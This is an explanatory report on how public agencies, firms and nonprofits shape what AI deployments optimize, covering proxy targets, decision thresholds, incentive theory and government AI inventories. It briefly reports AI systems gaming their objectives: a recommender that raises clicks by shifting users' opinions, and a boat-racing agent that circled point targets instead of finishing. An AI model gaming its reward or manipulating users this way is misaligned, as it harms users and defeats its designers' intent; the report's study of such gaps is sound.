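# How public agencies and profit-driven firms differ in what AI deployments are optimized for

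## What does it mean to say that an AI deployment is optimized for something?

An AI deployment is an AI system that an organization is using to rank, sort, predict or recommend. A hospital may use such a system to choose patients for extra nursing care, a bank to stop suspicious card payments, and a city to decide which buildings to inspect first. The same model can serve different ends in two deployments. Many people expect a government's system to serve the public and a company's system to make money. Testing that expectation requires evidence and a clear definition of "optimized for".

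A public agency is a part of government, such as a housing department or a tax office, that carries out legal duties and is funded mainly by a legislature or council. A firm sells goods or services, and its owners may keep the profit. Nonprofits, which include charities and many American hospitals, may earn a surplus but may not pay it out to owners. Economists call this rule the nondistribution constraint.

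Any of these organizations can be the operator of an AI system, meaning the one that puts it to use. Operators often get their systems from an outside supplier, called a vendor. A public body buys its system through procurement, the rules and steps by which government obtains goods and services from outside. The affected person is someone whose treatment depends on the system's output, and who may be neither its buyer nor its user.

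### Five places where a goal enters

In the narrow mathematical sense, training optimizes a model by adjusting its internal numbers until its predictions fit some recorded outcome as closely as possible. Goals such as the public good or profit come from the choices people make around the model, not from this procedure.

Suppose a city housing department buys a system that picks buildings for inspection. The stated purpose, or what the department says the system is for, is to protect tenants from dangerous housing. The target variable, the recorded outcome that developers train the model to predict or increase, is whether a past inspection ended in a citation, because the department has twenty years of citations on file but no direct record of danger. The department sets the threshold, the score above which the system or its operator acts, so that the list fills the inspectors' week. Managers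 judge the staff by a metric, the number of inspections closed per month. Under the payment terms, the vendor earns a fee for every citation upheld on appeal.

There is a decent reason for each choice, but together they pull the department toward buildings with a missing notice in the lobby, a violation that is common in the records, takes ten minutes to write up and is hard to contest. A failing boiler takes days to document, and if no inspector has entered the building for years, it leaves no citation for the model to learn from. Nobody at the department decided that notices matter more than boilers, and its stated purpose can stay the same throughout. The deployment objective is whatever the target variable, threshold, metric and payment terms jointly steer the system toward, which here is quick, provable citations.

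A system can also acquire an aim that its designers would have rejected. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a recommender that chooses posts to maximize clicks. Its designers want posts that suit the user's interests. But if polarizing posts change the user's opinions in a way that makes later clicks more predictable, the policy that gets the most clicks may be one that changes opinions. The framework identifies such cases by testing whether the system can raise its score by changing some other variable, here the user's opinions.

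### Proxies, and the case of the health algorithm

The housing department's citations are a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of what people actually want. Most target variables are proxies. An employer who wants good employees has to choose a measure from the personnel files, and *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) uses the example of rarely being late. People with an immigrant background may on average live further from work and so be late more often, which would lower their scores even where they outperform their colleagues. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) treats the ideal target as unobservable, with several reasonable proxies for it, and warns that an evaluation can depend heavily on which proxy the evaluator picks.

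*Measurement as Bricolage* (2025) reports interviews with fifteen data scientists in education and health care, who chose what their models would predict by working with the data they had. They wanted a target that was valid, but also simple, predictable, portable and modest in the resources it needed. When a target proved hard to predict, they might swap it for another. Convenience of this kind can change a system's objective in any organization, public or private.

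The best-known example is a commercial algorithm that American health systems and insurers used to find patients for "high-risk care management", programs that give people with complicated illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines the algorithm in live use, drawing on its inputs, scores and training target, which outside researchers rarely get. At the academic hospital in the study, patients who scored above the 97th percentile were automatically identified for enrollment, and those above the 55th were referred to their own doctors for consideration. The data covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients between 2013 and 2015.

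The algorithm's stated purpose was to predict complex health needs, but its target variable was total medical spending in the following year. It predicted spending well for both Black and White patients. Among those with the top 5 percent of scores, spending averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. But it was a poor measure of illness. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients.

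The gap arises because the health system spends about $1,801 a year less on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues point to barriers such as transport and competing demands from work, and to how doctors and patients interact. The algorithm did not take race as an input, but this did not prevent the gap, because an accurate forecast of spending reproduces any shortfall in spending.

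To isolate the effect of the target, the researchers trained three new models on the hospital's data, changing only the outcome each model predicted. They then looked at the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

| Target variable | Share of all spending in the top group | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top group | Black patients in the top group |
|---|---|---|---|
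| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the target from cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the Black share of the top group. The paper's better-known figures, 17.7 and 46.5 percent, come from a separate simulation that replaced healthier White patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until patients at the margin were equally ill. Doctors' discretion reduced the disparity only slightly. Black patients made up 19.2 percent of those enrolled, compared with the 29.2 percent expected if the same number of places had been filled by predicted chronic conditions.

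Nonprofit hospitals, academic groups and government agencies developed and used similar cost predictors, so the study does not support the conclusion that a company was putting money before patients. Cost was also a defensible target, because the programs aimed in part to save money. When the researchers contacted the manufacturer, it reproduced the result on its own data from about 3.7 million patients. The researchers and the manufacturer then changed only the model's target, to one that combined health with cost, and the measured bias fell by 84 percent.

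### What has followed since 2019

A good deal of research has since built on the study. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (2024) revisited the same care-management problem and showed that the choice of input variables also affects who gets selected. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) tested a method for spotting a distorted target early, using a sample of 1,024 patients.

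Practice seems to have changed less, at least in Medicaid, the American public insurance program for people on low incomes. *Comparing Alternative Approaches to Care Management Prioritization* (Sheth, Anders and colleagues, 2026) reports that Medicaid care programs still typically choose patients by predicted cost or hospital use. The paper's objection, which differs from Obermeyer's, is that these predictions don't measure how much a patient would benefit from the program. A comatose patient on a ventilator has very high predicted costs but, for the moment, almost nothing to gain from a care coordinator, while someone who has just started on insulin may gain a lot.

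Sheth and colleagues followed 9,266 high-risk adults in Washington State. One group of clinics kept ranking patients by their risk of an emergency visit or hospital stay, while the other switched to ranking them by how much the program would reduce that risk. Patients at the clinics that switched had 92.4 fewer of these visits and stays per 1,000 member-months than expected from the comparison group. This large effect deserves some caution because the clinics and the vendor, Waymark, decided together which clinics would switch, without randomization, and some of the authors work for Waymark.

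Analysts increasingly ask language models to build their predictors, which can leave the choice of target to the language model. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (Zhang and Coston, 2026) tested eleven models from OpenAI and Anthropic on a problem that often arises in such work, which is that past decisions affect recorded outcomes. A family that received help and then did well appears in the data as low-risk, so a model trained on the raw record may recommend against helping similar families.

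When the prompt gave no hint, none of the six earlier models avoided the trap in the child-welfare and health-care tasks. The five newer models avoided it in 23 percent of child-welfare responses and 2 percent of health-care responses. When the prompt spelled out the target, the assumption behind it and the procedure, the success rate rose to 99 to 100 percent. So the models can do the analysis once somebody has formulated the problem. Human reviewers may not provide that formulation. Zhang and Coston also cite an Anthropic experiment in which each AI agent was randomly assigned an outcome measure to promote, and 92 percent of expert analysts went along with their agent's measure.

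### The threshold, and who pays for mistakes

Even when a model has a perfect target, its output is a probability, and someone has to decide how high that probability must be before acting. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) describes this threshold as an adjustable setting that trades wrong flags against missed cases. The rule for choosing it is older than most machine learning. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) describes the version Pauker and Kassirer devised for doctors, who must often decide whether to treat before they are sure of the diagnosis. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) recommends the same approach for classifiers, which is to train the model on the data as given and then compute the best decision from its probabilities and the costs.

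The derivation takes three lines. Let *p* be the probability that a case is what the system is looking for, let *B* be what a correct flag is worth and *C* what a wrong flag costs, both measured against leaving the case alone. A flag then has the expected value

*pB* − (1 − *p*)*C*.

This is positive when *pB* > (1 − *p*)*C*, and collecting the terms in *p* gives the rule: flag when

*p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*).

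*B* and *C* must be measured from the same baseline, and Elkan shows how easily people go wrong by mixing baselines. Here *B* already includes the loss that a correct flag prevents, so adding a separate cost for missed cases would count that loss twice. Only the ratio of *B* to *C* affects the threshold. Standard learning methods implicitly use a cutoff of 0.5 when they maximize accuracy. That cutoff is right only if a correct flag is worth exactly as much as a wrong one costs.

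A bank that screens card payments might save $900 by stopping a fraudulent payment and lose $300 in total by stopping a legitimate one. Refusing a payment then saves money on average if the probability of fraud is above 300 / (900 + 300) = 0.25. The bank will therefore refuse some payments that are probably honest, which Elkan notes can be rational.

Suppose that $30 of the $300 falls on the bank, for a phone call and some ill will, and the other $270 falls on the customer stranded at a hotel desk. A bank that counts only its own losses would set its threshold at 30 / (900 + 30), or about 0.03. If a hundred payments each have a 10 percent chance of fraud, they all go through under the first threshold. Under the second, the bank refuses them all, saves $9,000 on ten frauds, loses $2,700 on ninety mistakes and comes out $6,300 ahead, while its customers lose $24,300. The same model, with the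 same accuracy, leads to more refusals under the second threshold because the bank ignores its customers' losses.

An operator can also flag too few cases. If it bears the full $300 but receives only $90 of the $900 benefit, it would wait for a probability of about 0.77. A hospital that pays for the nurses while someone else receives the savings may be in roughly that position. The calculation has no term for ownership, so a welfare office that suspends payments on suspicion would also arrive at 0.03 if the family bore the $270. Unlike the family, a bank's customer can switch to a competitor. Whether such differences are systematically related to ownership is a question for economic theory.

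Real thresholds vary widely with these judgments. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) applies the rule to deciding whether to keep a deceased donor's kidney in the allocation sequence or route it outside. The study gives wrongly keeping a kidney in sequence a weight of 1. As the weight on wrongly removing it rises from 0.1 to 9, the threshold for keeping it falls from about 0.91 to 0.10.

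Many operators never do this calculation. They have a fixed number of places or staff hours and work down the list until these run out. A cutoff at the 97th percentile is one example. Capacity then determines how many people the system selects, and the target variable determines who they are by setting the order of the list.

A claim about what a deployment is optimized for rests on facts that someone could look up: what the system predicts or rewards, who bears its errors, and who gets paid for what. The same test applies to a city, a company and a charity. These facts appear more often in technical documentation, appeal rules and contracts than in mission statements. At the Washington State clinics where patients are ranked by expected benefit, the system predicts a drop in emergency visits and hospital stays, and a patient whom the ranking wrongly passes over bears the error. The vendor,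 Waymark, has a savings-share contract that pays it part of the spending it prevents, so its income depends on that same drop.

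## Why would ownership change what a system is optimized for?

A bank and a welfare office that face the same gains and losses would calculate the same threshold. So if ownership matters, it matters indirectly, by changing which gains and losses affect the people who choose the target variable, the threshold and the payment terms. Economists developed the main arguments about this with teachers, prison wardens and building contractors in mind.

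A principal-agent model has a principal, who wants something done, and an agent, who does it and has interests of their own. Shareholders are the principals of a chief executive, a city council is the principal of its housing department, and the department is in turn the principal of its vendor. No principal can watch everything an agent does, so principals rely partly on pay and contracts to influence it.

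### Rewarding one task out of several

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) examines why most employers don't pay for results even when they can measure them. Its leading example is a dispute over teachers' pay. Reformers wanted to tie pay to test scores, and critics replied that teachers would drill students for the test and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing. The critics can be right even if the test measures basic skills perfectly and teachers respond strongly to money.

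The reason lies in how teachers divide their time. Let *B*₁ be the value of an extra hour spent on basic skills, which the test picks up, and *B*₂ the value of an extra hour spent on harder skills, which nothing measures. Let *k* be the time a teacher takes from the harder skills for each hour added to the basic ones. With an error-free test, the best bonus per hour of basic teaching is

*B*₁ − *kB*₂.

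In the full formula, the bonus is even smaller when the measure is noisy and the teacher dislikes risk. If *B*₁ is $10, *B*₂ is $12, and each added hour of drill displaces half an hour of harder teaching, the best bonus is $10 − $6 = $4. If it displaces a whole hour, the best bonus is $10 − $12 = −$2. A negative bonus would pay teachers to spoil the tests, so in practice the school should pay a flat salary, even though basic skills are worth having.

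This argument holds only if teachers do some of the unmeasured work without extra pay. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people don't mind working up to a point, and will divide their time within that limit as the employer asks.

The paper's theory of ownership complicates any simple contrast between public and private. An independent contractor owns the equipment and the customers' goodwill, so has good reason to look after them, and strong rewards for current output balance that reason. An employee owns neither, and the same rewards would lead to neglect of both. In the fast-food chains that Holmstrom and Milgrom cite, franchisees kept at least 90 percent of their sales after royalties, while managers of nearly identical company-owned restaurants typically got no explicit incentive pay. Both groups worked in the private sector. A data scientist at a bank draws a salary much as one at a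 tax office does, so any difference in what their systems are optimized for has to come from the goals of the organizations they work for.

### Agencies with many masters

To a first approximation, a company's owners want the same thing from it, and earnings and share prices roughly measure whether they are getting it (Tirole 1993, *The Internal Organization of Government*). Government agencies usually have several goals, some of which nobody can measure, and no agreed weights among them. The US Environmental Protection Agency, for example, has to curb pollution at a reasonable cost to industry. Even with perfect data on pollution and costs, a bonus scheme for its staff would have to specify how much cost a given reduction in pollution justifies, and what is reasonable depends on the available technology, unemployment and even atmospheric conditions.

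Agencies also often lack a comparable organization to be judged against. Investors can compare General Motors with Ford, but the national tax authority has counterparts only abroad. And an agency's ultimate principals, the public, disagree with one another and change their minds. Tirole describes all of these as differences of degree and expects them to produce weak formal incentives.

Having several masters weakens incentives further. Dixit's 1996 model shows this effect, and his *Incentives and Organizations in the Public Sector* (2002) reviews the theory alongside case studies of public bodies. A benefits office, for example, might answer to a legislative committee that rewards speed and an auditor who rewards accuracy. Time spent on one goal is taken from the other, so each master's reward partly cancels the other's. Masters who act separately therefore give weaker incentives than they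 would if they agreed on a joint scheme.

Reputation may steer officials even if bonuses don't. In Tirole's account, officials work on whatever their superiors, voters or future employers will look at, and this can become self-fulfilling. If everyone judges government lawyers by the number of cases they win, a lawyer who picks cases for their economic merit gets no credit for it. Few lawyers then bother, so employers can learn little about a lawyer's talent from the choice of cases and have no reason to start looking at it. Judging lawyers by the economic merit of their cases could be just as stable. A founding law, a forceful director or the staff's professional training may push an agency toward one standard or the other.

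The political scientist James Q. Wilson's 1989 book *Bureaucracy*, which Tirole draws on heavily, has many examples of the benefits and drawbacks of a clear mission. The Social Security Administration had a clear goal, to pay benefits on time and accurately, and it worked well. But Wilson found that agencies with a strong sense of mission give little attention to anything outside it. Diplomats took little interest in embassy security, and drug agents played down improper prescriptions by doctors. Prison officers concentrated on controlling inmates, regardless of official policy on rehabilitation or deterrence.

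Not everyone accepts these models' assumption that officials are self-interested. *Principled Agents* (The American Interest, 2013) takes its title from a 1994 article in which the political scientist John DiIulio criticized economists for explaining organizations this way. Some public servants do the work because they believe in it. That objection weakens the case for bonuses, but it doesn't determine how much weight each of an agency's goals should get. A devoted official at the Environmental Protection Agency, for example, still has to decide how much pollution is too much.

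A team that builds a predictive model for an agency also has no profit figure to give the model. The obvious places to find a target variable are the agency's case files and the laws that require it to inspect, pay or investigate.

### Contracts that leave things out

*The Proper Scope of Government* (Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) asks when a government should run a service itself and when it should hire a company. It argues that if a contract could cover every eventuality, the choice would make no difference, because the government could give an employee and a company the same instructions and get the same result. Ownership matters when the contract has gaps, because the owner decides what happens in them. Economists call this power a residual control right. A private prison operator can make any change to how the prison runs that the contract doesn't forbid, whereas a public warden needs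 the government's approval.

Suppose an AI system answers calls to a city helpline first and can pass callers to a person. Someone works out that the system could end more conversations without passing them on. The change would save $10 a case but cost callers an average of $15 in missed deadlines and wasted trips. Working it out takes effort worth $2 a case. The city's contract sets a price per case and a maximum waiting time, but does not cover whether callers get what they need.

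A contractor makes the change because it keeps the $10 and bears none of the $15. A salaried manager needs the city's approval. If the city cares about its callers, as the basic model assumes, it says no, so the manager has little reason to look for such ideas.

Now let the harm be only $4. The change has become worthwhile, and the contractor makes it as before. The manager and the city would bargain over a net saving of $6, but the manager's position is weak. If the city could get half the benefit of the idea by handing it to a replacement, the two sides have only the other half to split, which leaves the manager with $1.50. That doesn't cover $2 of effort, and the saving never happens. (A manager whom the city could not replace would get $3 and go ahead.)

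| Result per case, after $2 of effort | Harm of $15 | Harm of $4 |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone together | −$7.00 | +$4.00 |
| Contractor who makes the change | +$8.00 | +$8.00 |
| Salaried manager who proposes it | −$2.00 | −$0.50 |

The contractor's row is the same in both columns because the contractor's accounts don't include the harm. The manager's row is negative in both columns, which protects callers in one case and wastes money in the other.

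A harm of $15 falls outside the published model, which assumes that the harm from a cost cut never exceeds the savings, though Hart and colleagues say that the other case is easy to analyze. In that case, a city that found out in time could pay the contractor $12 to leave the helpline alone. Both would be better off than if the change went ahead, but the contractor would have profited from inventing something harmful.

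In the model, contractors have more reason than public managers to think of improvements as well as to cut costs. They can bargain for extra payment for an improvement, and the government can't simply replace them and use the idea. Hart and colleagues therefore conclude that private provision is always cheaper, while its quality may be higher or lower. They favor private companies for garbage collection, where careless work does little damage, and for weapons, where a contract can specify performance and innovation matters a great deal. They think the case for public provision is reasonably strong for prisons, and strongest for maximum-security ones.

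Their evidence on prisons is thin, as they admit. A Tennessee comparison found 214 injuries over fifteen months in a private prison, against 21 and 51 in two state prisons, but the state rated all three highly and suspected that they reported injuries differently. In Elizabeth, New Jersey, the company Esmor won an immigration detention contract with a low bid that assumed low wages. The contract turned out to allow it to hire people who had previously guarded goods in warehouses. Esmor also broke the contract by skimping on training, but the immigration service failed to enforce the terms, which can leave much the same gap as omitting them. Detainees rioted in June 1995.

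For an AI deployment, the valuable residual right is to retrain the model or move its threshold without asking. These changes may leave no visible trace, unlike a change of guards. A city that buys a system but leaves those decisions to the vendor has given up the control that matters in this theory, even if it owns the computers.

### From contracts to reward functions

The objective given to an AI system also has gaps. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares a contract with a reward function, the rule that scores an AI system's behavior during training. Designers, like people who draft contracts, can't foresee every situation. Specifying the ones they do foresee takes effort, and some of the things they want can't be specified. When OpenAI rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing video game, the system learned to circle around the targets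 that earned points and never finished the race. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield regard such gaps as routine and largely unavoidable, so the job is to design well despite them.

The lesson about teachers also applies to self-driving cars. It is fairly easy to reward a car for arriving quickly without speeding or crashing, but hard to reward it for accommodating other drivers. A designer may do better to reward quick arrival less strongly than is technically possible. Sometimes it is best to leave an easily measured outcome out of the objective altogether.

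But workers and trained models differ in how they handle what an incentive leaves out, and that difference matters for ownership. Suppose you hire someone to move boxes across a room, paying by the box, and a vase is in the way. The agreement doesn't mention vases, but the worker walks around it because they expect to pay for any damage, lose future work or feel ashamed. Law and custom have filled the gap in the agreement. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes ignores the vase. Like the box mover, a teacher on a flat salary may go beyond what the pay rewards and keep teaching creative thinking, but a trained model has no such habit.

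Public AI systems could differ less from private ones than public employees differ from private employees. An agency with a vague mandate has long relied on its caseworkers' judgment to supply what the rules omit. Once a model ranks the cases, it works from the recorded target, and the omissions remain unless somebody has the time and authority to override the ranking. A purchased system depends on both the vendor's contract and the model's objective, and both are incomplete. If neither accounts for the helpline caller's $15, the caller depends on someone at the city noticing the omission.

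Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest a partial remedy from economics, "sell the firm to the agent", which means giving the agent the full returns from its decisions. A social network might score its photo-tagging system on the network's size, advertising revenue and bad publicity, as well as on the tags. This is easier for a company than for a public agency, since much of what a company cares about eventually affects its revenue. The score would also omit any harm that never affects the company.

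### Organizations that cannot pay out a surplus

Nonprofits handle the $10 under a different legal rule, the nondistribution constraint, which bars them from distributing profits to the people who control them. The legal scholar Henry Hansmann named the constraint in a 1980 article, *The Role of Nonprofit Enterprise*, and explained it as an answer to "contract failure", which happens when buyers can't tell whether they got what they paid for. A donor who pays for meals in a distant country never sees the meals, so a company could serve fewer of them and pass the savings to its shareholders. A charity has no shareholders to pay, so its managers have less reason to cheat.

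The constraint limits what the organization may do with money, but the organization still needs money. Managers who save $10 a case can spend it on a new building, more services or, within limits, their own salaries. They also have less reason than an owner to keep costs down. Hansmann distinguished nonprofits funded by donations from "commercial" ones funded by fees, and many American hospitals are in the second group. A hospital that depends on insurers' payments has to consider what insurers pay for, regardless of its charter.

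### Where the contrast weakens

Competition can make a company take account of harm it would otherwise ignore. Hart and colleagues describe a limiting case in which users buy the service directly and can judge its quality, and suppliers compete at every quality level. A supplier that could save $10 by doing $15 of harm would then have to cut its price by $15, so it would have no reason to do the harm. Hart and colleagues think schools could come close to this case, because parents can judge them and move their children. They are less hopeful about hospitals, because patients often can't tell when a hospital has left out care to save money.

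What an AI system is optimized for depends heavily on whether the people it affects are also its customers. Shoppers can leave a store whose recommendations are useless, but callers to a city helpline can't take their question to another city, and the helpline's vendor only has to please the department that renews its contract. Reputation gives companies some reason to care about people who aren't their customers. After Google's software tagged photographs of Black people as gorillas, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield thought the offense had probably done the company some harm with users, advertisers and employees. But this pressure depends on the public seeing the failure, and a slightly unfair ranking may go unnoticed for years.

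The basic model's assumption that government is benevolent is also questionable. The economist William Niskanen argued in 1971 that officials seek larger budgets, since pay, staff and prestige tend to grow with them and legislators have trouble checking what an agency's work costs. Such an agency might welcome a system that finds more cases needing attention. Tirole counters that Wilson found many agencies refusing new tasks. He suggests that officials avoid work they may turn out to be bad at, though he concedes that fear of oversight or clashes of culture may better explain these refusals. Hart and colleagues also extend their model to governments that aren't benevolent. In that version, corrupt politicians privatize too much, because a private buyer will pay a larger bribe, and politicians who reward supporters with public jobs privatize too little.

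Officials may also care more about avoiding blame than about money. Christopher Hood, a scholar of public administration, has argued that they often do, because the public notices failures more than successes. *Bureaucratic Malaises and their Remedies in Public and Nonprofit Organizations* (2013) reports that many experts consider risk avoidance endemic in the public sector. An algorithm can appeal to a worried official because the decision then seems to come from a rule or a vendor. The effect on the threshold for flagging a case is harder to predict. A child-protection office will flag more families if it fears a headline about a child it missed, and fewer if its last scandal was about wrongly accused parents.

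Surveys of managers fit the theory of weak incentives better than the theory of vague goals. In 2000, Hal Rainey and Barry Bozeman reviewed two decades of research and found that surveys often failed to show the expected difference in goal ambiguity between public and private managers. *Public and Private Managers Perceptions of Red Tape*, by Rainey, Pandey and Bozeman, found that the two groups differed little on general questions about rule enforcement, but that public managers were much more likely to report that rules constrain the link between their performance and their pay and promotion. These findings don't rule out the theory of vague goals, since the goals of an agency that has settled on one mission, as in Tirole's account, could seem perfectly clear to the people who run it.

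Bozeman has also questioned the two categories. In his view, "publicness" is a matter of degree and depends on how far political authority, rather than the market, shapes what an organization does. Ownership is one part of this, alongside funding and outside control. A weapons maker that depends on government orders is quite public in this sense, and an agency funded by its own fees is less public than its legal status suggests.

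Some incentive problems don't depend on ownership. *Incentives, Equilibria, and the Limits of Healthcare AI* (Ercole, 2026) describes a theoretical example involving hospital wards. A ward that reports its free beds gets more patients and more work, while most of the benefit goes to the rest of the hospital. Each ward therefore does best by hiding free beds if the others do too. AI that drafts discharge summaries saves time but doesn't change this incentive. Forecasts that reveal hidden beds help only if someone acts on them and the penalty is large enough. The reliable way to change the wards' choice is to commit firmly, in advance, to sending extra staff to wards that disclose free beds. The same reasoning applies to public, commercial and charitable hospitals.

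### Four predictions

These arguments lead to four expectations that evidence about real deployments could contradict.

A firm will optimize its AI system for whatever earns or saves it money. If advertisers pay by the click, the firm will optimize for clicks, and if a bank bears the losses from fraud, it will optimize for reducing them. Firms will optimize for long-term satisfaction or fairness to the extent that customers or regulators can make them lose money for neglecting it. This prediction is wrong if firms regularly give up revenue to improve outcomes they could ignore at no cost.

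An agency's existing records and legal duties will shape what its system is optimized for. Inspectors have records of past citations, for example, so their model will predict citations. On this view, an agency's errors come more from convenience and habit than from greed, though they may still be serious. The view is wrong if agencies routinely collect new data on the harm they exist to prevent, or if they choose targets for the revenue they bring in even when they keep none of it.

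The gap will narrow when an agency or its vendor keeps the money. An agency that funds itself from the fines it imposes has some of the contractor's incentives, and so does a city whose vendor is paid a share of the savings. This prediction offers the clearest test of the four because ownership stays fixed. An office doing the same job should choose a different target or threshold after its payment terms change, and if it doesn't, that is strong evidence against the theory.

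What nonprofits optimize AI for will depend on where their revenue comes from. A nonprofit hospital funded by insurance payments will probably use AI much as a commercial hospital with the same insurers does, while a charity funded by donations will probably favor results it can show to donors. If nonprofit and commercial hospitals with the same patients and payers still choose systematically different targets, then the nondistribution constraint (the ban on distributing profits to those who control the organization), or the people it attracts, also affects the choice.

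## What do agencies and firms say their AI is for?

Few organizations publish the records needed to test these predictions properly. Stated purposes are easier to find because some governments publish lists of their AI systems and companies answer surveys. This evidence is weaker, but it covers thousands of systems and shows whether agencies and firms at least describe different aims.

### New York City's register

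New York is one of a few cities that publish a list of the algorithms their agencies use, according to Vital City's *AI and the City* (2026). A city law requires every agency to report its tools each year. The latest list, in the NYC Office of Technology & Innovation's *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (2026), covers 2025 and includes 86 tools at 19 agencies, up from 31 tools at 11 agencies in 2022. Another 39 agencies reported no tools for 2025.

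To get onto the list, a tool must analyze data using machine learning, predictive analytics or something similar, and it must make decisions, or help staff make them, that materially affect the public's rights, benefits, safety or interests. The law's definition, reproduced in NYC Open Data's *Algorithmic Tools Compliance Report*, leaves out tools that concern only internal management, such as ordering office supplies.

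The criteria produce some odd results. The list excludes an online form that applies eligibility rules from a state law, even though the form helps decide who gets a benefit, because fixed rules don't count as data analysis. It also excludes a model that predicts which city vehicles will break down, because the city sees no material effect on the public. The list includes a chatbot, because giving people information counts as a material effect. It also includes Photoshop when staff use its AI features on content for the public.

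Agencies label each tool with one of six purpose types and name any vendor involved.

| Purpose type | Tools | With a vendor | Without a vendor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information presentation | 38 | 38 | 0 |
| Data management | 21 | 9 | 12 |
| Resource allocation | 13 | 3 | 10 |
| Performance evaluation | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Risk management | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Triage | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Not specified | 1 | 1 | 0 |
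| Total | 86 | 60 | 26 |

The largest group, information presentation, consists mostly of captions, translation, chatbots and software for drafting text or editing images. The health department's laboratory uses 13 of the 21 data-management tools to read the genomes of viruses and bacteria. Only 13 of the 86 tools are labeled as distributing something scarce, such as housing vouchers, ambulances or school places.

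Every information-presentation tool involves an outside supplier, while ten of the 13 resource-allocation tools do not. Those ten have no vendor to pay, so contract terms such as a fee per citation or a share of savings can't have shaped their goals. But 13 tools in one city are a small sample, and "vendor" is a broad category here. It includes universities that work without payment, free trials from Microsoft, and the free version of Google's Gemini, which one agency used once to draw an app icon. The vendor's name is withheld in three entries. Some of the tools "without a vendor" are free programs that outside researchers wrote, particularly in the laboratory.

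The register also lists each tool's level of autonomy. Staff can use or ignore the output of 40 "informative" tools. Another 23 are "supervised" and act only with an employee's permission, while 11 are "monitored" and act unless an employee overrides them. The remaining 12 are fully autonomous, of which 11 present information and one detects floods from road-camera footage. None of the resource-allocation tools is fully autonomous.

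This grade is only partly reassuring because it describes just the last step, when staff decide what to do about a case. The register calls the child-welfare agency's tool informative, but the tool's ranking largely determines which cases staff review. The agency can give an extra quality review to about 3,000 of its roughly 50,000 investigations a year, and it picks the ones that the model ranks highest.

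The purpose labels describe a tool's task and give little information about goals. None of them means "save money", "raise revenue" or "keep people safe". Agencies also apply the labels inconsistently. Three agencies list facial recognition. The police file it under data management, the fire department files it under information presentation, and the Department of Investigation gives no purpose type. The number of entries depends on how agencies group their tools. Four mayoral offices share one entry for ChatGPT, while the health laboratory lists each of its 13 genome programs separately.

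### The federal inventory

The US government runs a much larger exercise through the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office. In *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), OMB tells agencies to explain, in their own words, what problem each AI use is meant to solve and what "expected benefits and positive outcomes" it will have for the agency's mission or the public. Agencies also describe the system's outputs and training data. The form has no field for the target variable, the threshold or the vendor's payment terms. Agencies have to describe potential impacts only for deployed systems they class as high-impact, so most entries describe a system's expected benefits but not who might lose from it.

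Agencies reported 3,611 AI uses for 2025, according to GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). Of these, 1,818 were deployed or in a pilot, according to Global Government Forum's April 2026 article on the inventory. Most of the rest were still in development or had been retired, so about half of the stated purposes were for systems that weren't in operation.

A third-party tally of the government's file, AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, puts science first with 758 uses. Administrative functions have 424, information technology 394, law enforcement 285, and health and medicine 272. Service delivery has 150 and benefits processing only 56. A single agency can change such totals substantially. NASA reported 425 uses, an increase of about 2,260 percent. Brookings researcher Valerie Wirtschafter told FedScoop that the government-wide growth probably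 came from both better reporting and new uses, as well as from NASA.

Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found that 54 percent of the Justice Department's AI uses support law enforcement, as do 36 percent of those at Homeland Security. At Veterans Affairs, 45 percent support health and medical services, and at the Social Security Administration, 52 percent support service delivery and benefits. This only loosely fits the prediction that legal duties shape what agencies use AI for, because a benefits office would file its system under benefits whether it wanted to pay people faster or pay fewer people.

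Vendors seem to play a large part in the systems that reach full use. Most 2025 entries don't list who developed the system. Among the more than 1,600 that do, contractors worked on about 63 percent, alone or with agency staff, and on 72 percent of the fully deployed ones. *AI in Action*, the CIO Council's official summary of the previous year's inventory, put in-house development at about half of all uses. Too many 2025 entries lack this information to infer a trend from the two figures.

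The inventory also has large gaps. The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies don't have to report. Brookings notes that the entries leave out AI deployed through the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the office the Trump administration set up in 2025 to cut waste and staff. Agencies may declare 20 common uses collectively, including transcribing meetings, editing images, scheduling social media posts and writing first drafts. These uses fill New York's largest category. The reporting rules account for much of the difference between the two lists, in which the city appears to use AI to communicate and the federal government appears to use it for science.

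Agencies reported 445 high-impact uses, which they must describe in more detail than other uses. The Biden administration had asked agencies to flag systems that "control or significantly influence" outcomes affecting rights or safety. The current test is whether the output is "the principal basis" for an outcome. Brookings matched entries across the two years and found 32 that were no longer flagged, including nine law-enforcement uses at the Justice Department. Agencies omitted some of the required information about managing risk for more than 85 percent of the deployed high-impact uses.

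### Benefits that governments seek

The OECD, an intergovernmental organization of mostly wealthy countries, provides an international comparison in *Governing with Artificial Intelligence*. Its experts collected 200 examples of government AI through desk research, discussions with officials and existing databases. They then coded each example by the benefits it could bring, allowing several benefits per example.

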